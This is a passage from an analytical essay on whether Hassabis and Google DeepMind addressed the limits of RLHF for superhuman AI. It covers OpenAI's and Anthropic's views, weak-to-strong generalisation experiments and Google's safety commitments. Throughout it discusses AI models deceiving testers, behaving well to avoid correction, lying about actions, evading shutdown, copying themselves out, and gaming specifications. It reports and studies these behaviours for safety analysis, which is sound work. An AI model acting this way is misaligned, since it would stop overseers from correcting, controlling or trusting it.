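This would save a lot of labour, but it is only as reliable as the final check by people. Suppose the rating model approves 100,000 answers, of which 5% are bad, and people re-examine 1,000 of them. If they recognise every bad answer, they will find about 50 and know that something is wrong. If the answers are so difficult that they recognise only one bad answer in five, they will find about 10 and conclude that the error rate is 1%. The system would appear to improve as its answers became harder to understand, even if the true error rate stayed the same.

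His example of successful self-training was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for two-player games such as chess and Go. It began with random moves, played itself tens of millions of times and learned from the results. DeepMind then tested it against outside opponents because, Hassabis said, "you don't know for sure" that a system is improving until you compare it with some external measure.

Games provide that measure easily. A beginner can't follow the best chess program's reasoning, but she can see which king is in checkmate. This is why AlphaZero could become so much better at chess than its makers. There is no equally clear test of whether a 10,000-line program is safe or a business plan is honest.

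AlphaFold is a better comparison, since it dealt with a real scientific problem. In July, Hassabis explained that it was trained partly on its own predictions, according to a reader's notes on Klein's *A.I. Could Solve Some of Humanity’s Hardest Problems. It Already Has* (2023), an interview for The New York Times. Scientists had worked out the structures of at most 150,000 proteins, a small training set. DeepMind trained a first version on these, then had it predict about a million more and estimate its confidence in each prediction. The team added the best 300,000 or so to the original data and trained the final system on the combined set.

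Training on its own predictions could have made AlphaFold repeat its mistakes with more confidence. DeepMind could tell that it hadn't, because AlphaFold's predictions matched new structures that biologists determined in the laboratory. Both of DeepMind's successes with self-training could therefore be tested without relying on human opinion. A chatbot's ratings would have to be calibrated against human opinion alone, on the tasks where that opinion is least reliable.

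The same notes contain the most direct link between RLHF and alignment in his interviews that year. People sometimes care about how a system reaches its goal as well as whether it does, so they have to add constraints, which RLHF can do. That explains why developers used it without predicting how long it would work. The notes also describe human feedback as "a noisy process" and very slow, but it is unclear whether Klein or Hassabis said so.

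Hassabis suggested that models might rate one another in some way, and that this might reduce the need for human raters. He did not present it as a way to supervise systems beyond human understanding. If RLHF failed on far more capable models, his suggestion would probably fail too, at least in the simple form he gave.

### Tests for deception and escape

Hassabis hoped that good tests would eventually do much of the raters' work. If a model passed, people would know it had certain properties and was reliable in particular ways. He told Nilay Patel that the tests of 2023 were not yet practical, partly because nobody had properly defined what they were supposed to measure. He thought defining it would take neuroscience, psychology and philosophy as well as computing, since researchers had not settled how to define many of the same terms even for the human brain.

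He told TIME that tests should check, for example, whether a system can deceive people or copy itself from one data centre to another. In October he also mentioned to The Guardian a test for whether a system would evade shutdown. A model that could do all of these things might be impossible to withdraw once something had gone wrong.

TIME asked Hassabis whether any capability would make him refuse to release Gemini. He said yes in principle, though probably not for several generations. If good tests existed and a system failed them, he said, "you wouldn't release it until you sorted that out". He said developers might fix it inside a "hardened sandbox", a sealed computer environment with strong security.

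These remarks would all still hold if RLHF failed. If anything, they suggest that he took that possibility seriously, because someone sure that training would make every future model honest would have little reason to test for deception.

Deception is also the hardest of his examples to test for. Computer records can show whether a model copied its files to another computer, but a model that is good at deceiving people might behave well because it has detected the test.

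Testing also doesn't fix the problems it finds. Suppose testers discover that a model has lied about deleting a file. The developers could use RLHF again, with raters marking down every lie they notice. The model might learn to be honest, or it might learn to tell lies that raters don't notice, and it would pass the original test either way. The phrase "sorted that out" therefore leaves open how developers would fix the problem.

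Hassabis told The Guardian that research should come before legislation, which is reasonable to the extent that a law can't require a test nobody has invented. He expected planning and memory to bring danger, and his own company was trying to add both. In July he had told Nilay Patel that these abilities were vital for AGI and for a useful everyday assistant. So the same research would improve Google's products and, by his account, make the missing tests more urgent.

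He gave a similar answer about combining systems. A language model might pass a question to a specialised program, such as one that folds proteins, and return the result. Nilay Patel pointed out that such combinations can behave in ways nobody predicted and that there was no rigorous way to test for this. Hassabis agreed that researchers should study it in advance. The possible harms he described involved bad actors and hostile states, though unexpected behaviour can also be dangerous when everyone involved means well.

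He also thought products were useful as tests. In July he said that once millions of people use a system every day, developers get "real-world feedback", which he called the best test of any system. Such feedback can reveal errors that users notice, such as an assistant booking the wrong hotel, but it is a poor way to discover that a system can deceive its users, because those it deceives don't know there is anything to report. His July comment was about measuring progress. A few months later he took the opposite view on the dangers of powerful systems, telling Dwarkesh Patel that "you don't want to be live A/B testing out in the world" with them.

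### When an interviewer asked him directly

In an interview published on 28 February 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis whether RLHF would work on a system more capable than its raters, which Nilay Patel and TIME had not asked him. The interview is good evidence of what Hassabis thought soon after 2023, but he may have thought differently in 2023.

Dwarkesh Patel said that models would soon work in areas where people were not clever enough to label the answers. He asked how anyone could tell a model whether its proposed change to a million-line program was what they had wanted. He added that if developers came to train models mainly on results, the models might no longer reason in ways that people could follow.

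When Dwarkesh Patel asked what it would take to align a system smarter than a human, Hassabis at first talked about capability instead. He said that a system has to be in touch with reality to achieve its goals, and that video and simulated worlds would help models understand physics. But a system could understand physics perfectly and still pursue a goal nobody intended. Patel separated capability from alignment and asked again.

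This time Hassabis said that he and his co-founder Shane Legg had been thinking about the problem since before they started DeepMind. He listed several ideas:

- **Better evaluations**, especially for whether a system can deceive people or smuggle out its own code.
- **Narrow AI tools**, which would specialise in one field and help scientists analyse what a more general system is doing.
- **Hardened sandboxes**, which would keep the AI in and hackers out while researchers experiment.
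- **Analysis of a model's inner workings**, to find out what concepts it has formed and keep track of what it knows.

Hassabis did not include RLHF in the list, but elsewhere in the interview he said that DeepMind had helped to pioneer it and that it could serve safety as well as performance. When Dwarkesh Patel asked about a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon, Hassabis named "more RLHF" as one possible fix, along with different guardrails or removing some training data. He seems to have regarded it as a way to correct a fault that testers had already found, a much smaller task than guaranteeing the behaviour of a system they can't understand.

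None of his ideas was ready. He said the evaluations for deception were not good enough. Earlier in the conversation he had doubted that researchers could even locate the part of a network where practice at coding improves its language. A sandbox makes experiments safer, but a system has to leave it to be of much use, and then people must decide whether to trust it. The narrow tools must be good enough to analyse a system more capable than its makers, yet limited enough that nobody needs to worry about controlling them too.

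Hassabis hoped that a trustworthy system might also explain itself. He said he could not find the moves that Garry Kasparov or Magnus Carlsen would play, but they could explain a move to him afterwards and he would understand it. This is a good account of how a weaker mind can check a stronger one, because a strong amateur can play through the variations Carlsen describes and see that each one wins.

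But Carlsen has no reason to mislead him, whereas a system that wanted approval for a bad plan could offer an explanation that sounds just as good, and outside chess there may be no quick way to test it. Hassabis recognised this, saying the approach would become possible if developers were confident that the system was revealing what it really thought. For that reason, he treated deception as a root problem. The system's explanations could help with many other safety questions, but someone would first have to establish its honesty by other means.

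Dwarkesh Patel asked Hassabis what he would need to know before he continued to develop a model that might rapidly improve itself. Hassabis replied that people needed "a lot more understanding of the systems" before he could even say confidently what the conditions should be. He said formal proofs of what a system can and can't do would be ideal but hard to get, so he would settle for limits established by experiment. He also said that if a model did something its developers had forbidden and then lied about it, they should ideally pause and find out why before going on.

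Hassabis did not say whether RLHF would scale. In the same interview he explained that even predictions of capability can fail when developers extend them over several orders of magnitude of computing power. He therefore preferred to increase computing power by no more than about a factor of ten at a time and to take new measurements at each step. He did not apply the point to alignment, but there is no obvious reason why safety measurements should extend any further. If they don't, he could learn something about the next model from Sparrow's results, but very little about AGI.

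Hassabis stated his view most plainly later still, in the reply to LeCun that he gave Mallaby for the 2026 biography. He said that nobody had yet found the safe way to build AI. He wasn't discussing RLHF, but he can't have thought that the chatbot training of 2023 was the safe way if nobody had found it. His remark that control might prove easier than expected leaves open the possibility that some method developed from RLHF will be part of the answer.

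## What other developers and researchers said about scaling alignment

Two of Google DeepMind's main rivals addressed scaling in 2023. OpenAI wrote that its alignment methods would not work on systems much smarter than people, and Anthropic described a range of cases in which such methods might or might not work. Some of Google DeepMind's own researchers also published serious doubts, mostly in places that only specialists read.

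### Anthropic's range and OpenAI's answer

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, said that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI systems to reliably behave well. It compared people supervising a more competent system to a chess novice looking for a grandmaster's bad moves.

Anthropic described three scenarios for how hard alignment would be, without predicting which was correct. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are "largely sufficient". These include RLHF and Constitutional AI, Anthropic's own technique, in which a model criticises and corrects its answers using a list of written principles. In the intermediate scenario, advanced AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but a great deal of scientific and engineering work would prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more capable than people, so nobody should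 build one.

RLHF would keep working as models become more capable only in Anthropic's optimistic scenario. Anthropic gave no probabilities for its scenarios, but it aimed its research mostly at the intermediate ones, where it thought the work would make the most difference.

Anthropic also warned that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. If its research went well, it expected to produce models that seemed aligned even on very hard tests, but a deceptive model might pass those tests too. For example, if an honest model would pass a test 99% of the time and a deceptive one 95%, a pass would raise the chance that a model is honest from 50% to only 51%. Anthropic hoped that studying the inner workings of models would eventually make it possible to tell honest models from deceptive ones.

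OpenAI was blunter in *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, which announced a new team to work out how to control superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. It wrote that RLHF depends on people's ability to supervise AI, and that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are, "so our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence".

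This is a prediction about whether RLHF would scale, and Hassabis said almost nothing like it that year. His interview with Nilay Patel came out five days later.

OpenAI's claim concerns superintelligence, which lies well beyond AGI in Hassabis's sense, so RLHF could fail on a superintelligent system and still work on one that roughly matches people. But OpenAI did not count on RLHF working at that level either. It planned to build a roughly human-level AI system to do alignment research, and then to use vast amounts of computing power to scale up that research. Even this first system would need a new training method, with AI models assisting in scalable oversight. OpenAI would then search the system automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its techniques caught them.

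OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, and gave it four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead the project. *AISN #14*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, questioned whether anyone could solve alignment once and for all. It also pointed out that people's intentions conflict, so a system that follows "human intent" has to follow some people's intentions over others'. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

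OpenAI's announcement was also a recruitment notice, and a company hiring researchers has good reason to describe a problem as unsolved but solvable. That motive doesn't make the statement less true. OpenAI, which had a very popular chatbot, was able to admit the limits of its training method without obvious harm to its business.

### What DeepMind's alignment team thought

On 7 March, the day before Anthropic's statement, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind published talk slides titled *DeepMind alignment team's strategy*. Their team expected AGI to come from scaled-up versions of existing models, fine-tuned with RLHF, and perhaps a few more fundamental inventions.

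They also thought that if this ended in an existential catastrophe, the most likely cause would be a mixture of two faults. One is specification gaming, in which a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not intend. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of rubbish it picks up might empty the bin onto the floor and start again. The other is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but not the wider world. A program trained on a game where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level may learn to run to the right and ignore a coin placed elsewhere.

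DeepMind's alignment team expected a power-seeking system to emerge mainly during RLHF, rather than in the earlier stage when a model learns from text, because RLHF tends to make models more goal-directed. Such a system might then behave well to avoid correction, so its developers would not notice the problem. This goes further than OpenAI's statement that it expected RLHF to stop working at some point, because it suggests the danger might appear during RLHF itself.

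The team did not say how likely any of this was. It still planned to use human feedback, including scalable oversight based on RLHF, with Sparrow as one of the projects. But it was less confident than OpenAI that such training would work by default, so it relied more on evaluations and on studying models' inner workings. It hoped its techniques would never have to withstand a misaligned superintelligence, because they would steer a model away from bad goals earlier in training.

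Krakovna and Shah noted that DeepMind had not officially endorsed the talk, and they later changed its title because some readers had mistaken the slides for a complete plan. An earlier post, *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, gave eight team members' views on Yudkowsky's case for expecting catastrophe and included a similar note that they did not speak for the company. The posts were public, but few people outside the field would have come across them.

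### What a model can do and what it tends to do

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) described methods for steering what models learn in training as "imperfect" and proposed two kinds of test. Ten of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others included Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The first kind of evaluation looks for dangerous capabilities. The paper lists nine, including hacking, deception, acquiring weapons and spreading copies of itself. The second looks at alignment, which here means whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully. Tests of capability do not show whether a model has this tendency.

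A capable model can cause extreme harm if a malicious person uses it or if the model itself tends towards harm. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested that developers assume the worst about users and alignment, and treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would then be enough to cause extreme harm.

They expected alignment to be much harder to test than capabilities. If a model breaks into a computer in an experiment, testers know it can hack. But a model that says it doesn't mind being shut down might act differently if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. To be confident about a tendency, testers have to cover a very wide range of situations, including some that nobody has thought of, and rule out the possibility that the model knows it is being tested.

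Shevlane and colleagues recommended that if an evaluation reveals a bad tendency, the developer should delay or pause training, study the cause, and then either change the training method or settle for a weaker model. Only a change of method would produce an aligned model of the intended strength, and the failed test doesn't show which change would work. Training the model on the test itself would only ruin the test, because the model could learn to pass without being aligned, much as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions checks with software that recognised when they were being tested.

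Developers who avoid doing this deliberately can still have a milder form of the problem. If they keep discarding methods whose models fail evaluations and keeping those whose models pass, they may over many years select for models that are good at seeming aligned. Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation "necessary but not sufficient". A developer with excellent tests but no adequate alignment method would know when to stop but have no safe way to continue.

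Hassabis called for much the same tests that summer, but his researchers were more explicit about what would remain unsolved once the tests existed.

### An experiment with a weak teacher

Until late 2023, researchers could mostly only argue about the scaling question, because nobody had a superhuman model on which to test human feedback. That December, OpenAI's new team studied it indirectly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small AI model to stand in for a human supervisor and a large one to stand in for a superhuman system.

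The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained a small model on a task with the correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of its labels were wrong.
2. They trained a large model on those faulty labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with a perfect teacher.

The question was how far the student in the second step would rise above its teacher. Burns and colleagues called their measure the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

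PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the student gets 75%, and the large model could get 90%, the PGR is 50%. The PGR is zero if the student only matches its teacher.

A large model can outperform a smaller one even when the smaller model's labels are its only guide to the task. Suppose the small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but misses sarcasm, so that a fifth of its labels are wrong. The large model has already been trained on millions of reviews and has learned the concept of a positive review, which fits most of the labels. Predicting the small model's mistakes as well would fit them slightly better, but the large model hasn't learned to do that. With limited training, it may rely on the concept it already has and label many of the sarcastic reviews correctly. The small model's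 labels would then have shown the large model which of its existing concepts to use, without teaching it anything new about reviews.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times more computing power to train than the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with simple training | Improvement with extra techniques |
|---|---|---|
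| 22 sets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense | About half, with GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close | Better results from training a chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | A further 10 to 20 points |

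The student models outperformed their teacher models in almost every case, which was encouraging. The best technique for the language questions rewarded the student for confidence, so it could keep its own answer when that differed from the teacher's. The student then copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes.

But the last row matters most for RLHF, because reward models predict which answer people prefer, and that task had the worst result. If a teacher judged 60% of comparisons correctly and the student was capable of 75%, recovering a tenth of the gap would bring the student to only 61.5%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF in its simple form "will likely scale poorly to superhuman models" without further work.

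The successful tasks had problems too. When the gap between the models was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 points more than training to the end. But the researchers had to use the correct answers to find that moment, and nobody would have those for a task beyond human ability.

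Burns and colleagues gave two reasons their results might be too optimistic. First, a superhuman model might learn to imitate its human raters, mistakes included, more readily than these students imitated small models. A large model has little experience of how small models go wrong, but it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a human rater will say. Second, the students had probably seen people solve similar problems in their training text, which made the knowledge easy to bring out, whereas superhuman knowledge would not be in any text.

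The experiment also left out the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF. It measured whether a student could give the right answer, but did not test a student that had a reason to give a wrong one.

The study is evidence that human feedback alone would probably not be enough, and that researchers could improve on it. It appeared after Hassabis's main 2023 statements, so he can't be blamed for not citing it. But the argument behind it was older, and his own alignment team had been working on it.

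### What was known by 2026

Google DeepMind published its own full account, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. Shah and colleagues considered a system as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, which they thought could plausibly exist by 2030. They saw no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level. They wrote that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult and gets harder as the gap widens, so for sufficiently powerful systems their approach "does not rely purely on human overseers".

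Shah and colleagues wanted AI systems to help people supervise AI. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge, who would notice errors she could not have found alone. The aim is for her to judge as well as she would if she understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think. They also planned further safeguards, such as monitoring and restricted access, in case the training failed. They called the plan a roadmap with many unsolved problems, and left the new risks of superintelligence for later.

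This kind of help has worked in some experiments but not reliably. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results "promising but mixed". CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find mistakes in other models' work, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. Debates between models helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that a weaker judge could rate a stronger model's answers better after a debate. It also cites an earlier finding that as models grow, their work becomes harder to criticise, though they also become better critics. Whether supervision keeps pace depends on whether their skill as critics grows faster than the difficulty of criticising their work.

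Researchers have also continued the weak-to-strong work. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a mostly mathematical study, traced the main limits to the weak teacher and the way the student is trained, so a more capable student does not by itself make up for a poor teacher. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) takes its title from another difficulty, which is that a reward model trained this way may improve on familiar data but not when preferences shift.

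In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported an experiment on the weak-to-strong problem with a pair of small open models. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in a week. Copies of Claude, Anthropic's own model, then worked on it for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

This result is only limited evidence that AI had nearly solved the problem. The agents could submit their ideas to a server that scored them, which is possible only when somebody has the correct answers. The student model had about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Chinchilla's 70 billion. The improvement also disappeared when Anthropic tried the method in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

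*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reported a broader test later in the year, with firmer results. AI agents devised training methods that reduced ten known faults, including deception and excessive flattery. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is direct evidence that alignment methods can scale, over a modest range. However, public benchmarks could already measure all ten faults.

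*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to check. AI systems doing this work could make systematic errors without intending to deceive, and people could miss them. A company could then become confident that it had aligned a model when it had not.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no leading laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. The evidence supports the doubts raised in 2023 about relying on human raters alone, and some optimism about AI-assisted supervision. It doesn't yet show that any method will work on systems much more capable than their supervisors.

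### Why Hassabis did not say the same

In 2023 Hassabis made no public statement about the limits of RLHF as direct as those in OpenAI's announcement or his own alignment team's slides. He may have left technical claims to his researchers, or Google DeepMind may have preferred not to admit, while building Gemini, that its main method of control might fail on the systems it hoped to build next.

The comparison with OpenAI is slightly unfair to Hassabis. OpenAI and Anthropic published considered statements on their websites, while he was answering journalists who had not asked about scaling alignment. Chief executives don't usually volunteer the limits of a training method to a general audience. He had also co-authored the Sparrow paper, which warned about human supervision. Google DeepMind let its staff publish even franker views, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined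 to hide the problem.

Hassabis did discuss other technical subjects in the same interviews, explaining how AlphaZero taught itself, why chatbots invent references and what their successors would need to plan. When Dwarkesh Patel finally asked him in 2024 about using RLHF on more capable systems, he answered at length but did not say whether it would scale. Because of the notes on the alignment team's posts, the frankest statements from inside DeepMind were not quite the company's own position. Google DeepMind's official roadmap, which acknowledged the limits of human oversight, came out almost two years after OpenAI's announcement.

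It would be strange for Hassabis to sign a statement about extinction and then keep quiet about RLHF to protect the company's image. The best argument that he did so is that a general warning does a company less harm than a specific one. "AI could be dangerous" applies to every developer, but "the method we use to control our chatbot may not work on its successors" invites people to ask why the company is building them. Still, the public evidence fits a division of labour, helped by interviewers who did not ask about RLHF, somewhat better than it fits deliberate avoidance.

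Internal company records could settle the matter. The note on Krakovna and Shah's slides was ordinary academic caution if they added it themselves, but it would suggest avoidance if managers insisted on it after refusing to publish an official version. Hassabis's briefing notes for the 2023 interviews would also help, especially if they advised him to avoid discussing RLHF, as would records of his private conversations with ministers that year. If he told ministers that existing alignment methods would not scale but never said so in public, it would be hard to attribute his silence to a division of labour.

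## Whether Google DeepMind's conduct matched the caution

None of Hassabis's 2023 warnings obliged him to do anything. He advised competitors to be careful, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and proposed institutions for governments to build. The promises that outsiders could later check came from Google DeepMind or from Google as a whole. A broken promise would not prove that Hassabis was insincere, and keeping the promises would be weak evidence of caution if they required very little.

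### The promises of 2023

Google or Google DeepMind took part in five sets of voluntary commitments between June and November.

| Date | Who promised | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Google DeepMind, with OpenAI and Anthropic | Give the British government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety |
| 21 July | Google, with six other companies | Follow eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and public trust |
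| 26 July | Google, with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Found the Frontier Model Forum and use it to share safety practices, research and information |
| 27 October | Google DeepMind, with five other companies | Publish its safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit |
| 2 November | Google and Google DeepMind, with eight other companies | Work with governments on testing the next generation of models |

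Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, spoke for the company in *Frontier Model Forum*, the joint announcement of the new body. Hassabis does not appear in it, but he ran the unit building Gemini, so much of the work of keeping these promises fell to him.

### The case for "bold and responsible"

Hassabis was already telling developers to be "bold and responsible" in early March 2023, Axios reported, seven weeks before the merger put him in charge of Google's main models. In July, he described competing while warning about AI as a "creative tension" and told Patel that being bold meant optimism about what AI could do for problems such as disease and climate change, while being responsible meant trying to foresee the harms.

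Almost any company could accept that description, because it doesn't say which word takes priority when they conflict. Patel asked whether Google's AI search summaries had to reach some level of truthfulness before being released to everyone. Hassabis called the reliability of ordinary search the "gold standard" and admitted that all generative systems were a long way from it, but he didn't name a minimum. He also thought the merged organisation might produce "even more and faster-paced breakthroughs" than before.

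There is a good argument for competing anyway. ChatGPT was already on the market, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have carried on without Google DeepMind. A laboratory with its own frontier model can test that model for dangerous abilities, help write the industry's standards and show rivals that a precaution is practical. Governments also listen to it. In his speech promising model access, Sunak boasted that Google had put its entire AI division under "the leadership of a Brit". A developer that stayed out, however cautious, would have had less influence on standards, rivals and governments.

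Critics can reply that every company in the race can make the same argument, and that each then gives the others a reason to hurry. Influence also matters little unless someone uses it to change what a company does.

Suppose that without Google DeepMind, other laboratories would reach AGI in ten years, with a 10% chance of disaster. Suppose also that its participation shortens this to eight years, and that losing two years of safety research adds three percentage points to the risk. Google DeepMind's influence would have to lower the risk by more than three points to reduce it overall. Nobody could measure either effect in 2023, and nobody can now. It is easier to check whether the company kept its promises and whether it ever gave anything up for the sake of caution.

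### What Britain got

In June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the three companies had committed to "early or priority access" so that researchers could build better tests. The "or" left the timing open, since early access suggests that officials see a model before the public does, but priority access could begin the day after its release. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had agreed to share.

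By October there was some access to the company's models. In its published response to the government, Google DeepMind (2023) said it was working with the British taskforce on "structured model access for selected researchers". Structured access usually lets researchers query a model under agreed conditions without receiving a copy. This is reasonable evidence that the company kept its promise of access for research. Sunak's words don't clearly contain a promise of testing before release, so it is impossible to say whether the company kept one.

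The October promise was easier to keep. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, and Google DeepMind did so. Its answer revealed more than most corporate documents of this kind. The company hoped that the next models' abilities would "far exceed" those of existing ones, and listed what such models might plausibly do, including hacking, deceiving people and helping to develop weapons. It added that a failure of alignment might lead a model to cause harm that nobody intended. But it did not say that human feedback might stop working, and it described RLHF only as a way to improve Google's chatbot, Bard.

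It also described a way to manage these risks, which it was still exploring:

1. Before training, the company would predict a model's performance and place it in a risk category, with a margin for error.
2. During training, staff would check that the model was not doing much better than predicted.
3. After training, the safeguards for that category would apply unless an expert committee agreed to relax them.

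Hassabis's advice had never said what test result should stop a release. Google DeepMind came close to filling that gap, but it had not set any limits, and it wrote that deciding how safe is safe enough is a "normative decision" that someone has to make legitimately. It did not publish a Frontier Safety Framework with specific levels of dangerous ability until May 2024, and it gave itself until early 2025 to put it into effect.

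On the second day of the Bletchley summit, governments and companies discussed who should test AI models. In its press release, the British government presented the result as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. *Safety Testing* (2023), its official statement of what was agreed, is weaker than the press release. Most of the plans in it are for governments, which would pay for public testing teams and develop shared methods. It says that tests should take place before and after release, and that developers have a responsibility to test their own models. The companies joined in a "shared ambition" to work together. The text is too vague for Google DeepMind to break, because it does not oblige the company to hand over a model by a certain date or to wait for the test results.

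The Frontier Model Forum made more definite plans for its first year, which were to identify good safety practices, set up secure ways to share information, and coordinate research in areas that included scalable oversight. It also promised a public library of tests for frontier models. *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members* (Confino, 2023) suggested that it might be "the first true A.I. lobby". Google kept its promise to found the Forum, which added Amazon and Meta as members in May 2024 and published technical reports on safety. How much the members shared in private, and whether any of them changed a model as a result, is not public.

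### The White House commitments

The commitments of July 2023 were the most detailed, and academics have since scored each company's record on them. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) listed eight commitments, which were to remain in effect until laws covered much the same issues. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted at the time that the text did not say who would audit the companies or hold them accountable.

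White House officials acknowledged that some companies were already doing some of what they promised, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Most already ran internal "red-teaming" exercises, in which testers act as attackers. The main new commitment was that all seven companies would let outsiders test their systems before release.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 eventual signatories had published by the end of 2024. Google scored 23 out of 30 (76.7%), behind OpenAI and Anthropic but well above the average of 53%.

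Google's 77% is a respectable score, but it measures public evidence of compliance rather than the share of promises Google kept. Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no adequate public evidence, and a company can guard its models well without publishing how. They also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company did something else that contradicted it, so a point could be generous. The two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers, largely because the commitments were ambiguous.

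The evidence on Google supports different verdicts for different commitments:

| Commitment | Google's public record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for listed dangers, with outside help | Internal red team and a public hacking contest in 2023; no credit from Wang and colleagues for covering every listed danger | Partly kept |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | Co-founded the Frontier Model Forum | Kept |
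| Protect unreleased model weights | Says it has a team for insider threats; few details | Impossible to judge from outside |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Extended its existing bug bounties to AI | Kept |
| Mark AI-made images and sound | Launched the watermarking tool SynthID; full marks from Wang and colleagues | Kept |
| Publish safety reports on major new models | Late and thin for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to critics | Kept poorly |
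| Research risks to society | Teams with power to block malicious users, among other work | Too vague to judge |
| Use AI for society's greatest challenges | AlphaFold and climate projects | Too vague to judge |

Hassabis had asked for testing more than anything else. For testing, the White House text lists biological, chemical and radiological risks, hacking, the use of tools, self-copying, and harms such as discrimination. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of red-teaming across the full range only for OpenAI and Anthropic. They also credited only those two companies with sharing non-public information with the government, because both had agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

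Google had done a lot of testing. Its own list of steps taken on the commitments includes a company-wide "Hack-AI-thon" in which hundreds of employees held more than 2,600 safety-focused conversations with a model. But the testers worked for Google, and the number of conversations measures their effort rather than what they found.

The scores probably understate what Google did to secure its model weights. Eleven companies scored zero and three scored two-thirds, so by elimination Google met one of the three criteria. Wang and colleagues found that only Anthropic described an insider-risk programme as part of its security standard, although Google DeepMind had told the British government in 2023 that it had a dedicated team for insider threats. That disclosure was one sentence in a long letter, which is weak evidence that the team works. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details,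 so an auditor with confidential access would be more useful than a scorecard.

### Gemini arrives

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, less than six weeks after Google DeepMind had described its tests to the British government. At the time of that description, the tests it was using on language models focused on harmful content, fairness and inclusion. Tests for biological risks, manipulation, hacking and self-copying were still in development. The company thought current models were unlikely to need them.

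In their announcement, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Gemini had gone through the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google model so far. They mentioned tests for bias and toxicity, research into hacking, persuasion and autonomy, and outside experts looking for problems Google had missed. They gave no results for the dangerous abilities. The following May, Google DeepMind (2024) said that it had "in the past few months" shared early research on critical capabilities such as deception. Outsiders therefore learned the results of such tests only after millions of people could use a version of the model.

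Google put Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, into Bard on the day it announced Gemini. It held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, for further safety checks, including red-teaming by outsiders, and released it in February 2024. This two-month delay is one of the better pieces of evidence for Hassabis's side, because Google was under great pressure to match GPT-4. Some of that time may have gone on ordinary product work, since Google was also still refining the model.

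The delay also closely fits the wording of the White House commitments. They covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 as an example of that frontier. Google claimed that Ultra beat the best existing results on most standard benchmarks, so Ultra was covered. It compared Pro with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, so Pro probably was not covered, which would have let Google release it immediately without breaking the commitments. When more companies signed in September, the White House changed the test to whether a model was more powerful than the company's own best. Under that wording, Pro might have been covered too.

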